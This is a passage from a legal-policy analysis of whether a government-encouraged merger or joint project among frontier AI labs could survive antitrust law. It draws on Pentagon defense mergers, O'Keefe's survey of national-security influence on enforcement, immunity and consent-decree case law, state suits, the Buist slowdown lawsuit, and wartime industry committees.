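The Pentagon cannot approve or block a merger under the antitrust laws. Under a 1996 internal directive, revised in 2017, it studies how deals between major suppliers would affect competition and military missions, then makes a recommendation to the antitrust agency handling the case. Before the 1994 report, it had hardly taken part in merger review as an institution, and individual officers sometimes testified on opposite sides of the same case.

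In the 1990s the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to merge. The Defense Science Board expected spending on military equipment to fall by 68 percent in real terms between 1985 and 1995, leaving factories half empty. In 1993 senior officials invited industry executives to a dinner, later known as the "Last Supper", and told them that many of their companies would not survive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*, a Pentagon study that year concluded that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one bomber builder instead of three. The Pentagon also helped pay for the mergers. By March 1997 it had let contractors claim more than $700 million in restructuring costs, in the hope of saving nearly $4 billion.

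McLaughlin gives figures for the results, mostly from a 2022 Pentagon report:

| Suppliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace and defense prime contractors | 51 | 5 |
| Tactical missile makers | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft makers | 8 | 3 |
| Satellite makers | 8 | 4 |

These mergers are the nearest American precedent for what the federal department in the example wants, because the government pressed rivals to combine and told them why. But the companies chose their own partners, and the mergers still had to go through antitrust review.

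The harm from defense mergers took time to appear. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the industry was more concentrated than at any time in 50 years but that military programs had not yet suffered. By 2022 the Pentagon regarded the lack of competition as itself a security risk. Kathleen Hicks, who became deputy defense secretary in 2021, told senators that extreme consolidation makes innovation harder, and that a diversity of ideas is an advantage over China and Russia. The Pentagon has more experience of such mergers than any other department and came to regret some of the results, which counts against the assumption that merging the AI labs would make the country safer.

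### Three deals and three answers

In 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman, another of the largest remaining contractors. This time the Pentagon objected, telling the Justice Department that the deal would reduce competition in military aircraft and electronics. The Justice Department sued in March 1998 with the Pentagon's support. Attorney General Janet Reno said the case was "about winning wars and saving lives" as well as money, since weaker competition could mean worse radar and aircraft. The companies abandoned the deal that July, before trial.

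In 2005, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two companies launching large military and spy satellites, proposed combining their rocket businesses in a joint venture called United Launch Alliance. The Pentagon supported the venture, telling the FTC that it would make access to space more reliable by keeping both families of rockets flying, and that this benefit outweighed the loss of competition. The FTC considered the venture anticompetitive but allowed it in October 2006.

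The FTC's conditions required the venture to treat all satellite makers equally, and required its parents to give other launch companies a fair chance when choosing rockets for satellites they were delivering to the government. All three companies had to protect rivals' confidential information. These conditions kept the venture from favoring its parents but did not restore the rivalry between the two rocket makers. SpaceX had sued to stop the deal, and a judge dismissed the case partly because SpaceX did not yet have a rocket that could compete for the launches. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 for such missions in 2015, almost nine years after the FTC's decision.

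In 2013, the aerospace company GenCorp bought the engine maker Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne for about $550 million. According to SpaceNews, the FTC concluded that the deal would give GenCorp a monopoly in one type of propulsion system for missile-defense interceptors. The FTC still closed its investigation without suing, mainly because the Pentagon wanted the deal for national security reasons.

So the Defense Science Board's advice was sound. The FTC accepted the national security argument twice in seven years, even though no court had ever let an illegal merger proceed because of it. But in both deals the government was the main customer for the products involved, so it would have paid much of any price increase.

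### O'Keefe's count of past conflicts

The most systematic look at this history is *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* by O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time. O'Keefe searched legal and historical writing for antitrust matters, from the First World War onward, in which security or foreign policy had played a substantial part. Some of the paper's entries cover a single lawsuit, while others cover a whole period, such as the defense mergers of 1985 to 1999.

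O'Keefe coded each case on five points: whether the security concern was about the same conduct as the antitrust concern, whether the government sued or held back, whether the president was involved, whether security and economics conflicted, and, if they did, which prevailed. The text gives the total as twelve cases, but the table lists eleven. Security and economics conflicted in seven of them.

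| Case, with O'Keefe's date | What security or foreign-policy officials wanted | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific Railroad, 1943 | No prosecution for price fixing | Security |
| International oil companies, 1952 | A weaker case | Security, generally |
| United Fruit, 1953 | A delay, and later a mild settlement | Security, generally |
| Uranium cartel, 1972 | Leniency, especially for foreign producers | Security, by inference |
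| AT&T, 1974 | No breakup | Economics |
| Transatlantic airlines, 1984 | An end to the investigation | Security |
| Pentagon merger review, 2015 | Stricter control of defense mergers | Economics |

National security concerns prevailed in all four conflicts that O'Keefe dates between 1940 and 1972, but economic concerns prevailed in two of the three since then. The earlier period included President Roosevelt's wartime suspension of antitrust cases and special treatment for the oil companies. O'Keefe suggests that economic concerns later prevailed more often because, from the late 1970s, judges and officials came to see consumer welfare as the main purpose of antitrust law. The end of the Cold War may also have contributed. If so, renewed rivalry between great powers could reverse the trend.

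The AT&T case is the best evidence for the change. The Justice Department sued in 1974 to break up the company's telephone system. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic forces, and that he had urged the attorney general to drop the case. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division, refused, and President Reagan backed him. AT&T agreed to the breakup in 1982. In 1984, however, Reagan halted an investigation into the collapse of the British airline Laker to avoid a quarrel with the British government.

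O'Keefe admits that seven conflicts are too few for firm conclusions. If the five security wins and two economic wins were put in random order, the first four would all be security wins one time in seven. O'Keefe generally dates a case from the start of serious enforcement, but lists the uranium case under 1972, when the cartel formed, even though O'Keefe reports that prosecutors learned of it and brought charges in 1978. Moving the case to 1978 gives security and economics two wins each since the mid-1970s. The table also omits United Launch Alliance and GenCorp, and adding them would put security ahead four to two in that period.

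A count of wins also combines a request for more control over mergers with requests for leniency. In the 2015 case, after Lockheed Martin bought the helicopter maker Sikorsky, the Pentagon asked for its own power to block deals on security grounds, but dropped the idea when the antitrust agencies objected. In the other six conflicts, security officials wanted leniency, as the merging labs would, and in five they got most of what they wanted. AT&T was the only company in the table against which the government fully enforced antitrust law despite the Pentagon's objection.

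Almost all of this leniency came from presidents and enforcement officials. O'Keefe found evidence that the president was involved in five of the seven conflicts. No judge ruled in any of them that national security excused a violation.

### How the Qualcomm case ended

When O'Keefe wrote, *FTC v. Qualcomm* was still in the courts, and two parts of the federal government had publicly disagreed in the case. The FTC accused Qualcomm, which makes the modem chips that connect phones to cellular networks, of using its patents to harm rival chipmakers. The FTC won in the trial court in May 2019, and the judge ordered Qualcomm to change how it licensed its patents.

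Qualcomm asked the federal appeals court in California to suspend the order while it appealed. The Justice Department supported Qualcomm against the FTC, arguing that the order would cut Qualcomm's spending on research and weaken the United States in 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. It attached a statement from a senior Pentagon official about China's strength in the field. The FTC replied that antitrust law does not allow for such arguments, and that competition would do more for innovation. In August 2019 the appeals court suspended the order, citing the security warnings among its reasons.

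A year later, on August 11, 2020, the appeals court threw out the whole order on ordinary antitrust grounds. It held that Qualcomm had no duty to license its patents to rival chipmakers, and that the FTC had not proved that Qualcomm's practices harmed competition in the relevant markets. The FTC decided in March 2021 not to go to the Supreme Court.

The Qualcomm case fits the pattern in *Alliant*. National security arguments helped Qualcomm get a temporary order, for which judges consider the public interest, but Qualcomm won the case itself on competition grounds. Because the court found no violation, it never had to decide whether national security could excuse one.

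### Applying this to Labs A, B and C

Unlike Alliant and Olin, the labs would have a federal department asking them to merge. For that to help them, the department would need to take an official position, preferably in a signed statement from its head. Testimony from a few generals that they personally favor the merger would not be enough. The statement would have to identify what the country would gain and explain why only a merger could achieve it.

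The explanation would be the hard part. In *Alliant* the judge considered each of the Army's alternatives, and the department in the example also has alternatives, such as security rules for separate labs and the joint project in variant 2. The possibility of a joint project is therefore an argument against the full merger. The department would have its strongest case if it could show that the labs had already tried to work together and failed, or that a vital team would break up without a merger.

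The department also can't accept higher prices on behalf of most of the customers who would pay them. When the Pentagon accepted a monopoly in rocket launches, it was largely accepting higher prices for itself. The three labs sell mainly to private customers, such as hospitals and software companies, which have not agreed to pay more for the sake of national defense. Conditions like those in the launch case could stop the combined lab from cutting off independent toolmakers or passing on their secrets, but a hospital would still have two fewer suppliers to choose from.

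The labs could follow McLaughlin's advice and present security as an efficiency, counting a better model for the military among the benefits of pooling their chips. A court could then consider the claim, but it would have to pass the same strict tests as any other efficiency claim.

Even if the Justice Department and the FTC accepted the security argument and did not challenge the merger, states and private plaintiffs could still sue. If a state asked for a preliminary injunction, the federal government would probably file a brief like the one in *Qualcomm*, and the judge could take it into account. But if a software company sued for treble damages after the merger, the court would decide whether the merger broke the law and how much the company had lost as a result, with no separate step for considering the public interest.

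In variant 3, Lab C's refusal would weaken the security case for merging A and B. The government would get only some of the chips and researchers it had said it needed, and C could testify that it was willing to do the same work under contract. Declining to merge is not an antitrust offense, though officials might be tempted to threaten C with an antitrust suit. O'Keefe found only one case in which the government used antitrust enforcement to pursue an unrelated foreign-policy aim. After a US-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954, the Eisenhower administration pressed ahead with a suit against United Fruit, partly to show that it was not acting on the company's behalf. Even in that case, prosecutors had found grounds to sue before foreign policy became a factor.

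## What a federal promise not to sue is worth

Suppose the federal department persuades the Justice Department and the FTC not to sue Labs A, B and C. Officials could give that assurance in several forms. None would prevent a state, a customer or a foreign government from taking legal action, and most would not prevent the same agency from suing later.

### Four kinds of assurance

| Assurance | What officials do | Whom it binds |
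|---|---|---|
| Closed investigation | The agency stops looking into the deal | Nobody; the agency can reopen the case |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department writes that it does not currently intend to challenge a plan the companies have described | Nobody, strictly speaking |
| Consent decree | The Justice Department sues, settles, and asks a judge to turn the settlement into a court order | The department and the companies |
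| Presidential instruction | The president tells the agencies not to sue | Federal officials, until a president withdraws it |

Agencies usually close merger investigations without explaining why. A&O Shearman's *DOJ merger investigation closure credits AI competition* describes an exception involving the proposed merger of Seismic and Highspot, two leading makers of software for sales teams. The Justice Department announced that it had closed its investigation because growing competition from AI would protect customers. The labs could use a similar statement in a later case as evidence of the department's view. But the department would have to give a different reason for closing an investigation of their merger, because the AI competition comes from the labs themselves.

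A business review letter would suit the joint project in variant 2 better than it would suit a full merger, because the Justice Department gives its view on a specific plan that has not yet begun. The department's regulation leaves it free to sue later, though the department also states there that it has never brought a criminal case over conduct that companies fully disclosed when they requested a letter. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions, which it can withdraw. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give frontier labs more room for joint safety work than the current debate suggests, though the routes vary in how much protection they offer.

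The FTC used to be largely independent of the White House, but a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the president as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The president could therefore settle the position of both agencies with a single instruction.

A federal promise not to sue might not settle the matter for long, and a reprieve can end even without a change of president. In the United Fruit case, the government suspended its suit for foreign-policy reasons, according to O'Keefe, but later pressed ahead with it.

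### Why official approval is not immunity

The leading case on official approval is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s, small refiners in the Midwest were selling surplus gasoline cheaply because they had nowhere to store it. The major oil companies agreed to keep prices from falling by buying the surplus, each from particular refiners. The Justice Department prosecuted them for price fixing.

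The companies replied that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. This was a serious argument at the time, because officials were trying to stabilize oil prices and the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had let the president exempt industry codes from the antitrust laws by approving them. But the companies had never obtained the approval the Act required, and they kept buying after the Supreme Court struck the Act down in 1935.

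The Court upheld the convictions. The companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programs or quietly approved them, because Congress had specified one way to get immunity and the companies had not used it. If informal approval were enough, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy in place of Congress.

*Philadelphia National Bank* applied the same idea to a merger that the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, had reviewed and approved under a federal statute. The Justice Department sued anyway and won. The Court held that a regulatory statute implicitly repeals the antitrust laws only where the two are plainly incompatible, and that bank regulation and section 7 could both apply. A signed request from a federal department would give the labs a weaker defense than the banks had, unless a statute gave the department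 power over mergers.

A contract with the government does not give a company antitrust immunity either. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electricity company cited restrictive terms in its contracts with a federal agency as a defense. The Supreme Court answered that government contracting officers "do not have the power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act".

Official assurances can help a defendant in a criminal case. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with polluting a river should have been allowed to show that federal regulations had misled it into thinking its conduct was lawful. Lab executives who joined variant 2 at the government's written request, and kept to its terms, would have a similar argument against prosecution, but it would not help them against a customer seeking damages.

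The labs might therefore ask the government to pay any damages they incurred. *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996) suggests they should be careful about relying on the government to do so. Chemical companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War under compulsory government orders. Veterans sued them, and the companies settled for $180 million. When two of the companies sought reimbursement from the government, the Supreme Court refused to infer any promise to pay. One reason was the Anti-Deficiency Act, which generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. An official who promised to cover the labs' damages would normally need a statute authorizing the promise.

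### When courts infer immunity

The main exception is implied immunity, which courts infer when another federal statute clearly conflicts with the antitrust laws. *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007) is the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on it. Investors had sued ten leading investment banks over their sales of newly issued shares in technology companies. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to make buyers promise to purchase more shares later at higher prices, or to pay unusually high commissions on other trades.

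The Court threw out the suit after considering four things:

- whether the conduct was central to what the securities laws regulate;
- whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power to supervise it;
- whether the SEC actually used that power;
- whether applying both sets of laws would risk conflicting demands on the banks.

The last point mattered because the SEC permits some kinds of cooperation among banks in a share sale and forbids others that look almost the same. Juries in antitrust cases could easily confuse the two, and banks might then avoid cooperation that the SEC wanted. The banks won even though the SEC disapproved of much of the conduct the investors alleged, so implied immunity doesn't depend on the regulator's approval of the conduct.

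The labs would fail this test today because no federal agency supervises competition among frontier labs the way the SEC supervises share sales. A new safety regulator whose job was to test models would not be enough, since it could do that whether there were four labs or two. The labs would pass only if a regulator had power over the merger or joint project itself, and there were a real risk that antitrust courts would order the opposite of what it required.

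A second, less settled line of cases concerns conduct that the government arranged. In 2002 a group of tax-software companies agreed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to give many taxpayers free online filing, and the IRS agreed not to offer a competing service. A 2005 renewal limited the free service to the lower-earning 70 percent of taxpayers. Stacie Byers, who had paid to file, sued Intuit and H&R Block, alleging that the limit amounted to price fixing.

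In *Byers v. Intuit* (2010), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the companies were immune because they had done what their agreement with the IRS provided for, and Congress had told the IRS to work with private companies to expand electronic filing. This is probably the most useful precedent for the labs. It differs from *Socony-Vacuum* because the agency set the terms openly and acted under a policy that Congress had adopted.

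If a federal department signed a contract that told the three labs to train a model together and set out what each would contribute, the labs would have a respectable argument that no customer could sue over the joint training. This argument would fit variant 2 best. The labs would need to find a statute in which Congress had asked the department to organize this kind of joint work, and the argument would not cover an agreement on what to charge hospitals.

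Variant 1 is a much harder case. *Byers* concerned a term in a renewable agreement, whereas a merger would permanently remove two competitors from every market where they sold, including those where the government had no interest. The decision also binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so a plaintiff in California could ask the courts there to reject it.

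### How a court reviews a settlement

A consent decree is the most formal of the four assurances and the only one a judge must approve. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement and take public comments. A judge then decides whether it serves the public interest. That review may change little, as the recent dispute over Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper Networks shows (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026).

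HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. Together with Cisco, the leader, they had more than 70 percent of the market. The Justice Department sued to block their merger in January 2025 and settled that June, less than two weeks before trial.

The Antitrust Division's lawyers wanted HPE to sell Juniper's entire wireless networking business. HPE refused and, after failing to persuade them to accept less, approached the Justice Department's chief of staff and the associate attorney general, who soon agreed to a settlement. HPE would sell Instant On, one of its own smaller product lines, and license some of Juniper's software. Former officials of the division objected that Instant On did not compete in the market the lawsuit was about.

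HPE's lobbying also involved national security. Its representatives met senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department. One of Gail Slater's deputies testified that Slater, who then ran the Antitrust Division, disagreed that creating a national champion would make the country safer. The settlement went ahead over the division's objections.

Twelve states and the District of Columbia asked to intervene. Judge Casey Pitts let them gather evidence and argue against the settlement, but not challenge the merger itself, which would have required a separate motion. In January 2026 Pitts refused to order the two companies to stop integrating their businesses during the review.

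On August 12, 2026, Judge Pitts approved the settlement. The government might have lost at trial, because HPE's and Juniper's market shares were fairly low. The assets HPE had to give up might help another company compete. If the judge rejected the settlement, the Justice Department could drop the case and leave the public with nothing. *HPE settlement judge cites limited power to shape US DOJ antitrust settlements* (Kowarski, Eichelberger and May, 2026) notes that the judge emphasized this last point.

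In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, the California Attorney General's office complains that the court approved the deal "under duress". Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts asked whether the Tunney Act had become a dead letter. Calling it one may go too far, since the states' evidence would not have come out without the review, though publicity was most of what the review achieved.

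A settlement with Labs A, B and C would be harder to defend on the evidence, because their 90 percent market share would make it hard for the government to argue that it might lose. The threat to walk away would still be just as effective. If the Justice Department never sued, there would be no settlement for a judge to review.

### States that disagree with Washington

In *California v. American Stores Co.* (1990), the Supreme Court confirmed how much a state can do after federal enforcers have finished with a merger. American Stores, which owned the fourth-largest supermarket chain in California, bought Lucky Stores, the largest. The FTC allowed the purchase on the condition that American Stores sell several stores. California sued the day after the FTC gave its final approval.

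American Stores argued that only the federal government could ask a court to break up a completed merger. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that states and private plaintiffs can also seek divestiture, an order to sell off a business. The company then settled by agreeing to sell 161 supermarkets. But the Court added that a judge may refuse to undo a merger if the plaintiff has waited too long, so a state that objected to the labs' merger would need to act quickly.

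States don't always win. In June 2019 a group of states led by New York and California sued to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint, a $26 billion deal that would cut the number of national wireless carriers from four to three. The Justice Department settled the following month, on terms meant to turn the satellite company Dish into a new fourth carrier. The Federal Communications Commission also approved the deal, and both agencies then supported it in court against the states.

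Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the companies in February 2020. He gave the federal approvals weight but did not treat them as binding. The evidence also showed that Sprint was struggling, and Marrero expected Dish to become a real competitor. The labs would find it difficult to use the same defense because Labs B and C are healthy. Dish could enter the wireless market by buying spectrum licenses and some stores, but a similar purchase would not be enough to make a new entrant a frontier lab.

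States are still bringing such cases. In September 2026, a group of them settled a suit to block Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in exchange for concessions, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*.

Federal non-enforcement is worth a lot when a merger case depends on difficult economics, because a state has fewer lawyers and economists than the federal government. It is worth less in a simple case such as a challenge to variant 1, where a state could start with the structural presumption and the labs' own sales figures.

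### Customers and rivals

A private plaintiff has to show standing, the right to bring this particular claim. In antitrust law the main hurdle is antitrust injury, meaning a loss that comes from reduced competition. The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick had bought failing bowling centers, and competing centers sued because they would have had more customers if those centers had closed. The Court rejected the claim because the plaintiffs' loss came from continued competition.

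*Cargill v. Monfort* (1986) extended the rule to suits to block a merger. The country's fifth-largest beef packer feared that two larger rivals would merge and then cut prices to win business. The Court held that losing profits to a competitor's lower prices was not antitrust injury.

Lab D's claim would therefore fail if it complained that the combined lab would build a better model and sell it for less. It would have a stronger claim if the merger led Lab B's parent to cut off the chips that Lab D rents. Customers could show antitrust injury more easily, because paying more for the same service is the standard example.

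Even customers face limits on suing. Under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), generally only those who bought directly from the violator can recover damages under federal antitrust law. A hospital that gets Lab A's model through a medical software firm would probably have to rely on state law, which allows such claims in many states. Consumer contracts may also require private arbitration and forbid class actions, and the Supreme Court has enforced such terms in antitrust disputes.

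The damages could still be very large. If the combined lab's direct customers would have paid the separate labs $40 billion a year, and the merger raises the price of the same services by 5 percent, those customers lose $2 billion a year. Plaintiffs can normally claim for the previous four years, so damages would be $8 billion, or $24 billion after trebling. The combined lab would also have to pay successful plaintiffs' legal fees.

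### The Buist lawsuit

Frontier labs already face a similar private suit, over an alleged agreement to slow down rather than a merger. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's AI service filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paid subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

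The complaint centers on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the labs to coordinate on slowing the improvement of their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes what the plaintiffs allege happened next. Within about an hour, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

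The plaintiffs also point to a working group of company representatives that they say had been meeting since July. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from executives' public statements and press reports. They have no secret emails or insider testimony, which price-fixing cases often depend on. They cite Amodei's remark that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also say that no waiver exists and that no agency compelled the conduct, to try to block an argument like the one that succeeded in *Byers*.

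The plaintiffs make one claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and ask for treble damages and an order against the alleged agreement. They argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so the same monthly price buys less if the labs agree to improve their models more slowly. They don't claim that their subscriptions became more expensive.

As of October 3, the companies had not responded to the complaint, and the court had not certified a class. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23, 2026.

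The plaintiffs have two obvious difficulties. First, the Supreme Court requires a complaint to contain facts that suggest a real agreement, and several executives can say they like the same essay without having agreed to anything. Altman's commitment and the reported joint work are better evidence of an agreement than Musk's three words. Second, the plaintiffs concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product the companies have shipped.

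A merger would remove the first difficulty, because the labs would sign a contract. It might also reduce the second, if prices rose soon after closing. These plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, which is a warning for any government that hopes to arrange matters quietly with the companies.

### RCA and a later administration

Federal agencies can also revisit old deals. The FTC let Facebook, now Meta, buy Instagram in 2012, but sued over the purchase in 2020. Meta won that monopoly case in 2025, after five years of litigation.

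The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) is the closest parallel to the labs' situation, because the government helped create the company it later sued. During the First World War, the US Navy took control of most American radio stations. General Electric (GE) had developed the best transmitter for long-distance messages, and in 1919 it was negotiating to sell it to the British Marconi company. Marconi already controlled the leading American radio company, and British companies dominated undersea telegraph cables. Navy officers feared that Britain would end up controlling most of the world's communications.

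In April 1919, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper urged GE not to make the sale. They wanted an American company to take over instead. GE agreed, created RCA that October, and had it buy Marconi's American business. RCA's charter limited foreign ownership to 20 percent, and Bullard attended its board meetings as the government's representative.

The Navy's support never became legal protection. Officers had worked on a formal agreement with GE, but Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who preferred government ownership of radio, did not sign it, and Congress passed no antitrust exemption.

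GE, the telephone company AT&T and others each owned patents that kept the others from making good radio equipment. In January 1920 the Navy urged GE and AT&T to find a solution. Over the next 18 months, GE, RCA, AT&T and Westinghouse agreed to share their patents and divided up the radio business. GE and RCA made their first agreements with military and long-distance communication in mind. Then home radio became popular, and the same patents gave the group great power over a large consumer market.

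The FTC filed a complaint against RCA in 1924 and dropped it in 1928. That year a bankrupt rival, the De Forest Radio Company, won an appeal against a contract term that made manufacturers buy RCA's tubes. In May 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA, GE, Westinghouse and AT&T for violating the Sherman Act. Herbert Hoover was by then the third president to take office since the Navy first approached GE under Woodrow Wilson.

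The case ended in a consent decree in November 1932, shortly before trial. GE and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA, a company they had built up with the government's encouragement, and their seats on its board. The group also had to open up its patent agreements. RCA survived as an independent company with a strong position in patents, and the Navy kept what it had wanted most, an American company in control of American radio.

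The same thing could happen to labs that merged for military reasons. A security agency might approach them about intelligence work or cyber defense, and ten years later their main business might be something else. Officials who had never met the original sponsors would then decide whether the merger was still a good idea.

### Laker and the limits of a president's order

RCA's backers had no clear promise from a president, but the airlines in the Laker affair got something close to one, at least about criminal prosecution. In 1977 the British entrepreneur Freddie Laker began selling cheap flights between London and New York under the name Skytrain. Larger airlines cut their fares to match, and Laker Airways collapsed in February 1982.

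That November, Laker's liquidator, who was collecting money for its creditors, sued several airlines in federal court in Washington. The liquidator alleged that Pan Am, TWA, British Airways and others had conspired to set fares low enough to drive Laker out of business, and had then pressed lenders not to rescue it. The liquidator sought more than $1 billion in trebled damages. In 1983 the Justice Department opened a grand jury investigation into possible crimes.

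The British government objected strongly to both cases. It believed its aviation treaty with the United States should govern transatlantic fares. It was also preparing to sell British Airways to private investors, who would not want to buy an airline facing a huge damages claim. It ordered British companies not to cooperate with the American proceedings. Courts in the two countries issued competing orders about whether the liquidator could continue, until July 1984, when Britain's highest court allowed the American suit to proceed.

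In November 1984, President Reagan ordered the Justice Department to end the grand jury investigation, citing foreign policy. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had asked him to end it. The order ended the risk of criminal charges from that investigation, but Reagan had no power to dismiss the liquidator's suit. The airlines settled it in 1985, paying about $48 million for Laker's creditors and others with claims, and another $8 million to Freddie Laker.

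The president's intervention was valuable because it spared executives a possible prosecution, and a conviction would have made the private case against the airlines much easier to win. But it took a friendly president, a determined ally and a diplomatic dispute to get that intervention, and the airlines still had to pay.

### Authorities outside the United States

A promise from Washington does not legally bind foreign competition authorities, which can review a merger of American companies that do enough business in their markets. In October 2000, GE agreed to buy Honeywell, a maker of aircraft electronics and engines, for about $42 billion. The Justice Department cleared the deal in May 2001 after the companies agreed to sell Honeywell's military helicopter engine business and make a concession on engine servicing.

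The European Commission blocked it two months later, fearing that GE would use its strength in large jet engines and its aircraft-leasing business to favor Honeywell's products and push out rivals. President George W. Bush had expressed concern before the decision, and American officials criticized it afterward, but the deal still failed. An EU court upheld the decision in 2005, although it found errors in some of the Commission's reasoning.

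A merger of frontier labs could easily fall under the same rules. The Commission's main test is whether the merging companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million. Companies that meet it must usually wait for approval before closing. If they go ahead anyway, the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide sales.

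China can also stop a deal between companies based elsewhere. The American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch company, in 2018 after waiting almost two years without getting Chinese approval. A lab with no Chinese customers would have less to fear, unless it belongs to a large technology group with suppliers or advertisers in China.

The combined lab could leave a foreign market and ignore its regulators. Leaving Europe would be expensive, and American customers with European offices might object. The US government could press its allies for approval, as Britain pressed Reagan over Laker, but it would be asking them to accept a near-monopoly whose stated purpose was to serve American security.

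## Wartime industry committees and suspended enforcement

The federal government asked rival companies to work together during two world wars, a depression and two oil crises. Officials wanted them to share advice, patents, tankers or machines, and hardly ever wanted them to merge. Labs A, B and C would therefore have many precedents for a joint project (variant 2) but very few for a full merger (variant 1).

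| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who approved it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board, 1917–18 | Presidential war powers, with no antitrust exemption | President Wilson | Wilson closed it after the armistice |
| Recovery codes, 1933–35 | National Industrial Recovery Act | The president, code by code | The Supreme Court struck them down |
| Clearance letters, 1941 | The Justice Department's choice of whom to prosecute | The attorney general | They lapsed as the war agencies closed |
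| Petroleum committees, 1941–46 | The same letters, extended to oil | The attorney general | The wartime oil agency closed |
| Section 12 certificates, 1942–47 | Act of Congress | The chairman of the War Production Board | Congress repealed the section |
| Postponed cases, from 1942 | An agreement between departments | President Roosevelt | Prosecutors revived cases after the war |
| Oil supply agreement, 1951–52 | Defense Production Act | President Truman | Europe no longer needed it |
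| Iranian consortium, from 1954 | The Justice Department's consent | The Eisenhower administration | Iran's 1979 revolution |
| Middle East Emergency Committee, 1956–57 | Defense Production Act | The attorney general | The Suez Canal reopened |

### The War Industries Board

The Council of National Defense, a body of six cabinet secretaries, created the War Industries Board in July 1917 to coordinate military buying. At first the board could do little more than advise. Its second chairman, Daniel Willard, resigned and complained of its lack of power, according to the encyclopedia entry *War Industries Board (WIB)*. In March 1918 President Wilson appointed Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street investor, as chairman. In May Wilson made the board independent under the Overman Act, which let him reorganize agencies for the war.

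Baruch's staff decided which orders factories should fill first and who should get scarce materials. The war encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes commodity sections, war service committees and a formally separate Price Fixing Committee. Officials ran the commodity sections, and each industry chose its own war service committee to deal with them. Earlier in 1917, executives had sat on government committees and advised on purchases from their own companies, until Congress restricted the practice that August.

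Congress never exempted the board's work from the Sherman Act. Steelmakers who settled a common price with the Price Fixing Committee relied on the Justice Department to leave them alone, which it did. In January 1918 the department also asked the Supreme Court to postpone several large antitrust cases, including one to break up U.S. Steel. A breakup would have drawn on private capital that the Treasury wanted for the war.

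The board coordinated companies without merging them. It told steel mills whom to supply, but the mills kept their owners and profits and were free to compete again when the board closed at the start of 1919.

Some businesses had liked the arrangement. Kirat and Marty describe how its defenders later cited the board as a model for giving trade associations a wider role and firmer legal protection. But in 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who had pooled figures on their prices and output and used their meetings to urge each other to produce less. If a crisis committee let Labs A, B and C compare training plans for a year, the labs might well want to continue afterward, and they would need new legal protection.

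### Recovery codes and Schechter

Congress tried something similar in peacetime, during the Great Depression, with the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. The Act let a trade group write a "code of fair competition" setting wages, hours and selling practices, and sometimes limits on prices or output. Before signing a code, the president was supposed to check that the group was representative and that the code would not promote monopoly. Once signed, the code bound every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it, and brought the antitrust exemption that the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had failed to obtain.

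More than 500 industries got codes. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow complained that large companies dominated many of the codes and used them against smaller rivals.

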